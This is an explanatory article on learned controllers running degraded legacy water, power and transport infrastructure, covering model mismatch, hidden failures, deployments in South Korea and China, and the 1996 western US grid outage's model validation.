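# AI Controllers on Degraded Legacy Infrastructure and Their Hidden Failure Modes

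## What is a learned controller, and what does it have to know about the plant?

Power grids, water networks and railways depend on automatic controllers, which read instruments, compare the readings with targets, and move valves, switches or motors to close the gap. Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, whether it is a pumping station, a grid region or a rail line. For most of the history of automation, people wrote the controller's rules by hand. A learned controller gets its decisions, or its model of the plant, from training on data or in simulation. Saving money is a large part of the appeal. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) reports that water systems account for 7 to 8 per cent of global electricity use, mainly through pumping. A controller that anticipates demand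 and prices can pump when electricity is cheap.

The equipment a learned controller runs is often much older than its software. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, traces much of today's industrial control to adding computing to existing physical systems, which have long life cycles. A legacy system is older equipment and software still in service, often with incomplete records and no maker's support. A degraded system no longer performs as it did when last measured, because parts have worn, corroded, clogged or failed. A forty-year-old pump may be legacy equipment and still perform as it did in a recent test, while a year of moving sand can degrade a new pump. A system is both legacy and degraded when its condition no longer matches its documents and nobody has the records, parts or expertise to establish how far it has changed.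 A controller trained from those documents learns to run a somewhat different plant from the one it will command. Any such difference between the plant and the model used to train, tune or check its controller is called model mismatch.

### A pressure zone and its controls

A pressure zone is a part of a water network that the utility keeps at its own pressure. The example here is an imaginary zone on a hill, with invented figures but standard hydraulic equations. Water engineers state pressure as "head", the height of the water column it would support, and 10 metres of head is about 14 pounds per square inch (psi). An incoming main delivers water at 20 metres of head to a pump at the foot of the hill. The pump adds 40 metres, and two identical mains carry the water to streets 25 metres higher up. A sensor measures the pressure at the pump's outlet.

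A small industrial computer in the pump house is the local controller. It compares the sensor's reading with a target value, called the setpoint, which here is 60 metres. It speeds the pump up when the reading is below 60 and slows it down when the reading is above 60. The pump is the actuator, the part that physically acts on the plant. This arrangement is called feedback because the sensor measures the effect of each action, and that measurement affects the next one. The local controller needs very little information about the plant and can work without figures for demand or the pump's age, as long as more speed gives more pressure and the reading comes from the right place.

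The layer above, supervisory control, chooses setpoints and schedules for local controllers. In the layout NIST describes, a control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. The supervisory layer in the hill zone might lower the setpoint at night to reduce leakage and raise it before breakfast. Choosing the setpoint does require knowledge of the plant, because it depends on predicting whether the top streets will still have water at that setpoint and demand.

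Feedback also works only within limits. A pump at full speed cannot go faster, however low the reading falls. *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics* (Taha and Kazma, 2026) defines stability as the return of pressures and flows to steady values after a disturbance, and controllability as the ability of pumps and valves to change pressures, flows and tank levels. A zone whose pump is already at full speed can be stable at a pressure that is too low, with no way left to raise it.

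Utilities add protective devices that act regardless of what the controller commands. A booster pump, which raises the pressure of water already in the mains, can pull the incoming main towards a vacuum if it draws too hard, and dirty groundwater can then enter through leaks. Virginia's waterworks rules require an intake pressure of at least 20 psi in normal operation for most booster pumps, with an automatic cutoff or regulating valve to keep the suction line from dropping below 10 psi. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Booster Pumps* rule requires automatic equipment that prevents the pump from lowering pressure anywhere in the distribution system below 20 psi (about 14 metres of water). The counterpart on a power grid is the protective relay, which detects a fault and opens a circuit breaker.

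### Where the controller's picture of the plant comes from

Much of the research on water control starts from EPANET, an open-source hydraulic simulator that utilities use widely. An engineer enters the pipe lengths, diameters and roughness, the pump curves and the valve positions, largely from as-built records, which are the drawings, maps or database entries that are supposed to show what a crew installed. EPANET then finds the flows and pressures that balance across the network at each time step. Even with faultless records, it does not resolve the swing in pressure after a pump trips, as Taha and Kazma point out, because it treats each step as a steady state and leaves out the inertia of the water in the pipes.

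The mildest form of learned control uses learning only to make a forecast. A program trained on the zone's flow-meter history predicts tomorrow's demand, and a conventional optimiser searches for the cheapest setpoints that keep the top streets supplied. The optimiser's information about the pump and pipes comes from the hydraulic model, and so from the as-built records rather than operating logs. If the pump cannot meet the predicted demand, even an excellent forecast will not help.

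Predictive control with a learned model goes further. The controller uses a model fitted to data to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, then measures again and replans. Ürkmez and colleagues designed such a controller for Randers, a Danish city of about 64,000 people, planning 24 hours ahead in hourly steps. They reduced a network of 4,549 nodes to a short linear equation for the water levels in its tanks:

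rate of change of levels = A × levels + B₁ × pump flows + B₂ × total demand + error

To find A, B₁ and B₂, they ran the city's EPANET model from many starting conditions and fitted the equation to the output. They set the limits on the error term using the largest discrepancy between the equation and EPANET. Their controller plans for every error within those limits. Under ordinary errors, it kept the tanks within bounds for 100 simulated days, while a version that ignored errors broke the bounds 391 times. But the test plant was the fitted equation itself, with errors drawn from within the same limits. The result therefore covers the simplification of EPANET into a linear equation, but not whether EPANET matches the real network in Randers, because they used no measured tank levels in the fit.

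The third form is a policy, a rule that turns readings into actions, trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The training program tries actions, collects a numerical reward (in the hill zone, perhaps a penalty for each minute of low pressure and each kilowatt-hour), and adjusts the policy until the reward stops improving. Early attempts go badly, which is a strong reason to train in a simulator. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, observe that the usual training environments offer unlimited samples and "harmless exploration", and that skill learned there need not carry over to tasks where data are scarce and the dynamics change. Their own suite of environments is meant to be more realistic and includes a municipal water network. But they list that network as neither partially observable nor non-stationary, which means that the policy's readings cover everything important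 and the plant does not age.

Studies of learned controllers use simulators in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) allows a hydraulic simulation to replace the real network where live pressure data are missing. *WaterAdmin* (2026), in which AI agents set pumps and valves, keeps the node and pipe data of a standard 97-node test network and lets pumps run at up to three times their base speed. By the usual pump equation, triple speed means nine times the head at zero flow. The EPANET simulator will compute that head even though a real pump could not supply it if its base speed were anywhere near its rating. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) replaces EPANET with a neural network while training a chlorine-dosing controller. The neural network learns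 to imitate EPANET one step at a time, with each prediction feeding the next.

The alternative is to learn from the utility's own logs. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used a real utility's readings, taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023, for a system of six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. It trained its RL policy in a machine-learned simulation of that system. Logs have an advantage over drawings because they record how the worn pump actually behaved. But they contain little data on conditions that operators avoided. If a zone has never run on one main, there is no record of how it behaves on one main. Logs also go out of date as the plant changes. Gradual change in the plant or its data that makes a trained model less accurate is called drift. Drift can widen the sim-to-real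 gap, which is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the real plant, long after a successful launch.

### Wrong parameter, wrong structure, false measurement

A worn pump is the simplest mismatch: the model has the right parts with a wrong number attached. In the standard pump curve that Taha and Kazma use, with the common exponent of 2, the head a pump adds is

H = s²h₀ − rq²

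where s is speed as a fraction of full speed, h₀ the head at full speed and zero flow, r the pump's internal resistance and q the flow. Suppose the file gives h₀ = 60 metres and r = 0.004, with flow in litres per second. At 50 litres per second the pump should add the required 40 metres at 91 per cent speed. Wear has in fact brought h₀ down to 54 and r up to 0.0056, so at that speed the pump adds only 31. Feedback makes good the loss by running the pump at full speed, and the outlet reads 60 metres as before. The evening peak is another matter. At 60 litres per second the model predicts that 95 per cent speed will do, while the real pump at full speed falls 6 metres short.

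Pipes have parameters too, and small changes in some of them have large effects. In the friction formula the same authors give, resistance varies with the inverse fifth power of diameter. Deposits that reduce a pipe's diameter by a tenth therefore raise its resistance by about 70 per cent, not counting the effect of a rougher wall.

Now suppose the pump is sound, but a valve on one of the two mains up the hill is shut, although the record shows it as open. The model's structure is then wrong because it includes a route that water cannot take. Head loss in a main grows with the square of the flow. At a total flow of 60 litres per second, each main should carry half and lose 3 metres of head. With one main shut, the other carries all the water and loses 12 metres, so the top streets get 23 metres of head instead of 32. The sensor at the pump outlet still reads 60 litres per second, so the local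 controller makes no correction.

*A Hybrid Method for Calibration of Unknown Partially/Fully Closed Valves* lists the common causes of unknown valve closures: poor or missing documentation, valves left closed inadvertently, errors in data transfer, and mechanical failure. The usual methods for estimating a network's state from instrument readings do little to catch these errors because, according to *Topological State Estimation in Water Distribution Systems*, they assume that pump and valve positions are known.

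An error in a model's structure can also look like an error in a parameter. If an engineer measures the low pressure at the top of the hill and adjusts pipe roughness until the model agrees, a fourfold resistance in both mains reproduces the reading at every flow. If a crew then closes the working main for a night repair, with demand at 10 litres per second, the model predicts a head loss of little more than a metre through the other main, but the streets actually lose their water. The unknowns in a network model typically outnumber the measurements, as *Enhancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Calibration of Drinking Water Distribution Networks* (2024) notes. Many different sets of values can therefore match the data, which makes such false fits hard to rule out.

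Sophocleous, Savic and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in water mains network modelling for improved operations*, generated artificial field readings from a model of a real district with two valves shut, one cross-connection open and four known leaks. They then used an optimiser to find the leaks. When it ignored unknown valve positions and altered pipe roughness, it put all four leaks in the wrong places and overstated the leakage. When it identified the valve positions first, it found every leak, and its error score fell from 143 to 0.1. Even with that near-perfect fit, it estimated the roughness of the cast-iron pipes at 0.5 millimetres, when the true value was 2.5.

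The remaining kind of mismatch is a false measurement. The hill zone's pump and valves are as recorded, but the value labelled "pump outlet" comes from a sensor on a neighbouring zone's main, which stays at 55 metres. The local controller speeds up the pump to close a gap of 5 metres, but the reading does not change, so the pump reaches full speed and stays there. At night, when little water is flowing, the real outlet pressure approaches 80 metres. The same feedback that compensated for the worn pump causes the excess pressure here. Training on this sensor's logs would make matters worse, because a model fitted to them would predict that pump speed has no effect on pressure. The mathematics of the loop explains how any of these kinds of error can grow into oscillation or instability.

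### Hidden failures

Some of these faults are obvious right away. Others have no effect until a particular day, and reliability engineers were writing about them long before learned control. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, divided scheduled maintenance into four tasks: inspecting an item for signs of coming failure, reworking it before a set age, discarding it before a set age, and inspecting it for failures that have already occurred but aren't evident to the operating crew. The last task is needed because some equipment has a job only in emergencies. If the low-suction cutoff in the hill zone has seized, it won't affect the pump until the incoming main loses pressure.

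Power engineers took up the idea for protective relays. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a 1994 report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defined a hidden failure as a defect that remains undetected until another system event causes it to start a cascading outage. Examples include a failed component, an inappropriate setting or a wrong external connection. A hidden failure's "region of vulnerability" is the part of the grid in which an event will activate the defect. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996) drew on a study of significant disturbances in North America from 1984 to 1988, in which relays were involved "one way or another" in 75 per cent of the major ones. The figure is loose, because involvement does not always mean a hidden defect. Phadke and Thorp describe a common pattern in which a nearby fault or overload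 exposes a relay that was already defective, the relay disconnects a healthy line, and a grid under strain loses capacity it needed.

Whether a defect stays hidden depends on how the parts connect. Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, gives the example of a relay scheme that monitors a transmission line in three zones. The contact for the nearest zone can trip the line by itself, so if it sticks closed, the line goes out at once and the defect is obvious. The contact for the farthest zone can trip the line only in series with a timer, which gives other relays time to clear a distant fault first. If the timer contact sticks closed, nothing changes until a distant fault occurs, and then the line trips without the delay. Elizondo de la Garza also extended the idea of hidden failures from relay hardware to every element of the protection chain, and to outdated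 settings and human error, which brings it close to the problem of bad records.

In its general sense, a hidden failure is a defect that does not show in normal operation and appears only when some other event calls on the faulty part. Phadke (2004), in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, adds that such failures are rare but can be catastrophic when the system is under stress. The shut valve on the hill is a clear case, and the night repair is the event that exposes it. The worn pump is a partial case because, although good control can mask wear, anyone who compares the pump's speed with the old curve can see that it is running faster.

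All of this work concerned conventional equipment, whose relays followed fixed logic and did not learn. Applying the term to a learned controller is an analogy, but a close one. A policy trained in a simulator with two open mains may run the real zone acceptably for years with only one open. Its error does not matter until that main bursts. Its commands then rely on a pipe that carries no water, and the zone may depend on a suction cutoff that nobody has tested since it was installed.

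## Where do learned controllers run grids, water systems and transport today?

The harm a wrong model can do depends partly on how its output is used. In the hill zone, software with the least authority would only forecast tomorrow's demand, and an operator or a conventional program would decide how to respond. With more authority, it would recommend a setpoint, such as 55 metres, which an operator could accept or reject. At the next level, it would send the setpoint to the pump's local controller automatically. With the most authority, it would operate the equipment directly, for example by stopping the pump or closing a valve. The last two levels are both closed-loop control, meaning the feedback runs through the software and nobody approves its commands.

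In cases that operators and researchers had documented by late 2026, most learned software in power grids only forecasts or advises. Closed-loop control has gone furthest in South Korean water treatment, where trained models set chemical doses every few minutes. China has at least one grid pilot in which a reinforcement learning agent sends commands to equipment.

### Forecasts and advice

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023 after five years of research, according to Verdict. An interviewee told Verdict that the company would stop using its old model once staff had confidence in the new one. Until then, staff can compare the two forecasts and look for the cause of any large disagreement. Utility Dive, a trade publication, lists load and weather forecasting among the established uses of deep learning at utilities,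 along with managing trees near power lines and coordinating customers' batteries and solar panels.

A forecast has a much greater effect on operations when an automatic scheduler uses it as an input. A demand forecast that is too low can cause the scheduler to leave too few generators running, even though the forecasting software sends them no commands.

In Pinghu, in China's Zhejiang province, an AI model called Qihang advises the local grid's dispatchers. A dispatcher at State Grid's Jiaxing company told China Daily (2025) that the model had cut the time they spent retrieving information by 30 per cent and made handling critical operations over 40 per cent more efficient. Both figures come from the company, and neither measures whether the dispatchers made better decisions. The company is extending the model to other county-level subsidiaries.

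The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced in November 2026 that it was expanding SMART, an air traffic planning system, nationwide. Days later, on 13 November, a ground stop halted flights across the country. *AI Is the Punching Bag. Accountability Is the Point* (Smith, 2026) recounts how the timing raised suspicions about AI. The FAA's preliminary explanation was that excessive network traffic had destabilised telecommunications equipment, and it cited router work as one of the circumstances. A planning tool counts as forecasting and advice as long as people still decide which flights to hold.

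Adaptive traffic signals have more direct control, because they change the lights themselves, but not all of them are learned controllers in the sense used here. SCOOT, for example, which British engineers developed in the 1970s, uses a hand-built traffic model and conventional optimisation to adjust signal timings to the traffic its detectors count.

### Voltage control and dispatch in power grids

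Grid operators hold voltage within a few per cent of its nominal value by adjusting generators, transformers and capacitor banks. Much of this was automatic long before RL. France, Italy and China have built systems in which local regulators respond within seconds, a regional layer responds within minutes, and a top layer recalculates the regional setpoints every 15 minutes to several hours. Claims for learned voltage control therefore need to be tested against conventional systems that already work.

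Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced an RL agent called Grid Mind in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it in simulation and tested it on a standard model with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still called practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Several of them worked for ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states, and they had access to its production model of about 21,000 buses. But they ran their agents only on models of the grid.

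*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in the control centre of a province in East China. It takes in a snapshot of the live grid every five minutes, and its possible actions include changing generator voltage setpoints, transformer settings and capacitor switches. The researchers collected about 9,000 snapshots, trained the agent on about 6,000 and tested it on the rest. The agent cleared every voltage violation in the test set within two rounds of action. When the researchers also rewarded it for reducing transmission losses, it cut those losses by about 1 per cent on average.

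The paper describes this as a test in a live operational environment, with the agent's actions added to those of the existing automatic voltage control. But its detailed results come from replaying recorded snapshots in the control centre's power-flow software, so the 1 per cent saving was calculated, not metered. The researchers used the same software to train and test the agent, so the test could not have exposed an error in the software's model of the grid. They recommend updating the training daily and checking the quality of incoming data before the agent acts on it.

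A pilot in Xinchang County, also in Zhejiang, has reached the top of the scale. On 12 June 2026 solar output surged, and power began to flow backwards through a local grid that normally carries it towards customers. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an RL dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five lines, which ended the reverse flow. The agent acted directly on the grid, and the effect of its action depended on an accurate map of how the lines connect.

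The evidence for the agent's benefits is weaker. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the area's renewable consumption rate rose by about 32 per cent on the previous year. Weather, demand and the number of solar panels also change from year to year, and the report does not separate their effects from the agent's. One successful afternoon shows that the agent has authority over equipment, but it is very little evidence of how often the agent will be wrong.

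### Water treatment in South Korea

K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, routinely uses learned control, much of it to set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle out of the water. Under manual control, an operator tests samples in a laboratory, compares the results with a reference table and sets the dose. This can take more than half an hour after a sudden change in the incoming water.

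Shin (2025) describes the automatic version in a K-water presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*. Software reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, and sorts it into one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae. A regression model then predicts the dose, which the plant injects and corrects using later readings. Similar models cover eight treatment processes. They run every one to five minutes and control valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules, so K-water's system combines automatic setpoints with direct control of equipment.

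K-water fits its models to one to three years of plant data with standard methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours, not reinforcement learning. Both methods predict by averaging recorded cases, so neither can recommend a dose higher than the highest in its training data. If a flood brings muddier water than any in those years, any further increase in dose has to come from feedback based on the later readings.

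The software also schedules pumps. To save electricity, it looks for the combination of pumps that delivers only the minimum pressure the reservoirs need. This removes the spare pressure that, in a zone like the one on the hill, would compensate for a worn pump or a narrowed pipe.

Notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in chemical dosing at K-water's Hwaseong plant as "minimal". The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day and has 25 employees, who work in teams of four. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, states that the plant adjusts to cloudy storm water without manual intervention.

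K-water's savings are harder to establish. Shin gives a 4 per cent reduction in chemicals for the first trial at Hwaseong, in 2019 and 2020. Blue Dot Network, which certified the plant in late 2025, gives 14 per cent. A World Economic Forum award citation, which appears in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, gives 19 per cent for K-water as a whole. These figures may all be correct for different dates and plants, but the amount of coagulant a plant needs also varies with the weather, and none of the figures has a baseline year or a comparison plant. The two later sources both report a 10 per cent cut in power consumption.

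Shin puts the saving at about $6.8 million a year. Blue Dot Network reports almost the same amount, 9.5 billion won, as the projected saving if K-water extended the system to 43 plants, so Shin's figure is probably a projection too. The largest part is the $3.15 million that K-water expects to save by replacing staff inspections with automatic monitoring, compared with $1.94 million for chemicals and $1.44 million for electricity. Hidden failures are a concern here because a person walking round a plant can notice a fault where nobody thought to put a sensor.

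Shin's slides list all 43 plants as established, but don't show how many of the eight processes run automatically at each one. Other South Korean operators are following. Daejeon announced that automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong works would be fully operational from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The same newspaper's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a more cautious design that a national research institute has demonstrated. Seven models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the works, tests each prediction before the real plant uses it. This test should catch some bad doses, but not those caused by an error the twin shares with the models.

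The engineering company SK ecoplant has moved its wastewater software from advising operators to acting without them. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports a test the company itself ran from February to July 2024 at a plant that can treat 70,000 cubic metres a day. The blowers that supply oxygen to the microbes used 37 per cent less energy. Operators usually leave such blowers on a high setting because adjusting them day and night is difficult. A conventional controller that followed the measured oxygen level would presumably also have saved some of that energy, so the test does not measure how much of the saving came from learning.

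Other projects are still at the planning stage. Busan Metropolitan City plans to finish an autonomous drinking-water works in 2029 as part of rebuilding an existing one. Yongin's wastewater trial runs until the end of 2028 and aims to cut energy use by 10 to 15 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin City to Boost Wastewater Treatment Efficiency with AI*.

Treatment works are a favourable place to start using learned control because the equipment is on one staffed site and a bad coagulant dose soon shows up as cloudy water. Pipes under a city are much harder to inspect, and studies of learned pump control in distribution networks have mostly relied on simulators. Even at its treatment works, K-water had to expand conventional automation before adding learned control, and its slides still list the quality of basic data as needing improvement. We can therefore learn little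 from the best-documented deployments about how learned control would perform on equipment with poor records.

### What holds utilities back

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that power utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs have limited its wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, but the problem would be serious on old infrastructure. Suppose the software lowers the pressure setpoint in a hilly part of a water network, and the highest streets lose pressure. To find the cause, an investigator needs the readings the software received at that moment, the version of the model it was running and the command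 it sent. Without the readings, nobody can tell whether the measurement or the model was wrong, and the two faults need different repairs.

Companies that want to sell the technology tend to blame regulators for slow adoption. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, advocates complain of years of rejections, as rising power prices make new spending harder to justify. One of them, Kim Getgen, runs an organisation that connects technology providers with the industry and so has an interest in faster adoption. New York's regulators have their own concerns, and warned in September 2026 of a "growing dependency" on AI.

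Much of the argument in 2026 has been about generative AI, which is a different technology from a model that predicts a coagulant dose. In *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* (Water Online, September 2026), six water-sector specialists describe a debate split between promises that generative AI will transform almost everything and warnings about connecting autonomous agents to critical infrastructure. They find some truth in both positions but think neither helps a utility decide what to do now.

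### When advice works like control

An operator who routinely accepts recommendations turns an advice system into something close to a closed loop. Suppose the hill zone's software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, and five of them would cut off water to the top streets. An operator who catches four of the five and accepts the rest has an acceptance rate of 99.6 per cent. An operator who approves everything has a rate of 100 per cent, which is almost the same, but lets through all five harmful recommendations instead of one, just as automatic setpoints would.

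Bad recommendations are hard to catch, even for a conscientious operator. According to China Daily, grid dispatchers have to interpret fault data and the responses of protective devices, often under heavy time pressure. If a system like Qihang both retrieves the information and gives the advice, dispatchers may end up checking its advice against material it selected. The operator on the hill has a similar problem, because the control-room map draws on the same as-built record as the model. The map shows the shut valve as open, so a recommendation that relies on the blocked main looks reasonable.

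When operators routinely accept a model's advice, they can also affect the model's next version. Huang, Chen and colleagues report in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most machine-learning systems for coagulant dosing learn from operators' judgements, which vary between operators. Once operators follow a model's advice, the plant's logs record the model's doses as the operators' own choices. An engineer who retrains the model on those logs may mistake its past errors for expert judgement.

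## How far do records and models of old infrastructure differ from the real thing?

Engineers can measure a model's errors most easily after an accident, because they can replay the event in the model and compare the result with recordings. On 10 August 1996 the power grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost electricity. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes a simulation of the day's events in the grid's official model, in which the disturbance died away and the grid stayed stable.

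Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network. The grid they studied had conventional controls that did not learn. The outage still matters for learned control because utilities relied on the model in their planning and operating studies, and anyone building a simulator to train a controller for that grid would probably have started from the same data.

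### Swings that grew when the model said they would fade

Power was flowing heavily from Canada and the Northwest towards California that afternoon, and several major lines were already out of service. Programmes to protect migrating fish had limited generation on the lower Columbia River, which left less equipment there to support the voltage. At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW) sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its load moved to other lines, two of which failed about five minutes later. Then faulty protection at the McNary dam began to disconnect thirteen generators, one after another.

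Generators in the north and south began speeding up and slowing down against each other about once every four seconds, and the power on the lines between them rose and fell. About 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped, the lines to California disconnected and the grid split into separate sections.

A large grid always swings a little after a disturbance, and damping is the effect that makes the swings die out. Engineers express it as a ratio, ζ (zeta), usually in per cent. The size of each swing compared with the one before is

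next swing ÷ this swing = e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²))

*Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) illustrates damping of 10, 3 and 1 per cent. By the formula, each swing is about 53, 83 and 94 per cent as large as the one before, respectively. At zero damping the swings stay the same size, and at negative damping they grow because the grid's own equipment adds energy to them.

On the day, damping began near zero. It fell to −2.66 per cent, at which each swing is 18 per cent larger than the last, and ended at −7.62 per cent, at which each is 62 per cent larger. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers from Powertech Labs put the damping in the official model at 8.1 per cent, which would have made each swing 40 per cent smaller than the last.

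The model's figure of 8.1 per cent would have been about right a few hours earlier. In the same discussion, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives a measured damping of 8.4 per cent at 10:52 that morning, when a large braking resistor briefly loaded the grid. By 15:42 damping had fallen to 3.5 per cent. Someone who compared the model with the morning measurement could have concluded that the model was sound.

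### What the official model left out

The official model used data that individual utilities had supplied and their coordinating council had combined. Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings.

The official model of the Pacific Intertie, a direct-current line from the Columbia River to Los Angeles, represented it as a simple link with one converter station at each end and constant power. The real line had newer converters working in parallel with older ones that still contained mercury-arc equipment from 1970. As the voltage sagged, the older converters reached their limits and lost control of the current during the low part of each swing. The line then began to swing with the rest of the grid, which made the oscillation worse.

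Two of the other changes concerned how generators respond when frequency falls. The model had no automatic generation control, the software that raises output at selected plants to restore the balance between supply and demand. On the day, that software raised output at three dams, which pushed more power through lines already under strain. The model also assumed that large steam plants would raise output promptly, although their boilers can take minutes to respond. Partly as a result, the simulated dip in frequency was only 60 per cent as deep as the real one. The fourth change added the voltage controls on the lower Columbia dams, because limits in those controls had prevented the generators from giving more support.

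Even then, the simulated grid had more damping than the real one, so they looked at how the model represented customers' equipment. The official model assumed that demand in the Northwest and Canada drew constant current, so a 5 per cent fall in voltage would also cut the power drawn by 5 per cent and relieve a weakened grid. But it was a hot day, and much of the demand came from air conditioners and irrigation pumps. A motor driving a steady load takes nearly the same power when the voltage drops, so it gives much less relief. With motors in the model, the simulated damping went from zero to −2.62 per cent and then −6.35 per cent, close to the recorded values.

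Most of these errors were in the model's structure, such as a missing control system, so correcting a few numbers in the old database would not have fixed them.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues adjusted their model until it reproduced the same recordings they tested it on. The Powertech engineers also reproduced the growing swings, using constant-power loads and a simpler version of the direct-current line, but their model pointed to a different repair. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors to support the voltage would have prevented the outage. The Powertech engineers calculated that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages, and that adjusting the stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues objected that some of the Powertech changes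 had no physical basis, and that a model that fit one set of conditions well might fail in another. The same false-fit problem arose in the hill zone, where rougher pipes and a shut valve explained the same pressure reading.

Load models are still hard to trust. According to NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), a presentation for a North American grid-measurement group, engineers can tune these models to reproduce past events, but the models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

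Some engineers had known about most of the errors for years. Hauer wrote that a working group of the council had studied the model from 1988 to 1994 and reported nearly all of them, except possibly those involving the direct-current line. The group had also warned that planners were underestimating the risk of slow north–south swings. Hauer blamed a loss of collective knowledge as utilities restructured. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that engineering staff had shrunk, and added that the working group's recommendations had been approved but not carried out.

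After the outage, the council required western power plants to test their equipment and update the results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Repeated testing is necessary because the grid keeps changing. To help generators survive sudden faults, utilities in the 1980s fitted them with faster exciters, which control a generator's magnetic field. Trudnowski notes that the new exciters also unintentionally reduced damping. From about 2015, solar power in southern California changed the flows on the lines from Oregon, and the damping problem began to ease. Even a model that matched the 1996 grid perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to the grid today. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the same process on a smaller scale, in which discrepancies that seem insignificant individually accumulate until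 they matter.

### New plants with unreliable records

Newer equipment can also have poor records and models. Inverter-based resources are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. Most are fairly new, and software determines how they behave. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which many of these plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totalled nearly 15,000 MW, of which about 10,000 MW occurred between 2020 and 2024. NERC lists poor models and poor studies among the contributing causes.

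NERC then compared records for 150 plants, not necessarily those in the disturbances. For each setting, it had up to four values: the one the owner reported as installed, the one the owner entered by hand as model data, the one in the owner's model file, and the one in the model of the whole interconnection (the synchronised grid the plant belongs to). The table shows the share of plants for which two sources agreed.

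| Setting | Range across all pairs of sources | Installed value against interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 81–96% | 87% |
| Down-droop gain | 30–69% | 30% |
| Up-droop gain | 41–70% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | 35–68% | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | 33–70% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through starts | 27–93% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through starts | 37–95% | 37% |

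Droop determines how strongly a plant reacts when the grid's frequency moves away from its normal 60 hertz. It is the percentage change in frequency that would change the plant's output by its full rating. With 5 per cent droop, that change is 3 hertz, so a 100 MW plant cuts its output by 10 MW when frequency is 0.3 hertz too high. With 2.5 per cent droop, it cuts 20 MW. The gain is the inverse of the droop, so a higher gain means a stronger reaction. The deadband is a range around 60 hertz within which the plant does not react.

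The down-droop gain applies when frequency is too high and plants must cut their output. Solar plants can do this more easily than they can raise output, which is possible only if they have been holding some power back. If the interconnection-wide model has the wrong gain for many plants, a simulation may show frequency recovering when the real plants would cut too little, or may fail to show that they would cut too much.

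The interconnection-wide model usually shows correctly whether a plant responds to frequency, but often has a different value for how much it responds. Even the good result for the on/off setting needs some caution, because two lists that each had nine out of ten entries set to "on" would agree about 82 per cent of the time even if one were shuffled.

The ride-through settings also show why agreement between records is weak evidence of what is installed. These settings fix the voltage at which a plant switches to a special mode for getting through a disturbance. For low voltage, the owners' hand-entered model data matched their model files at 93 per cent of plants, but the model files matched the reported installed settings at only 38 per cent.

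Owners reported the "installed" values themselves, and some may have reported them wrongly. NERC also does not give the size of the disagreements, so a mismatch could be a small rounding difference or a large error. But where two records truly conflict, at least one must be wrong, and NERC judged the problem serious enough to call for a Level 3 alert.

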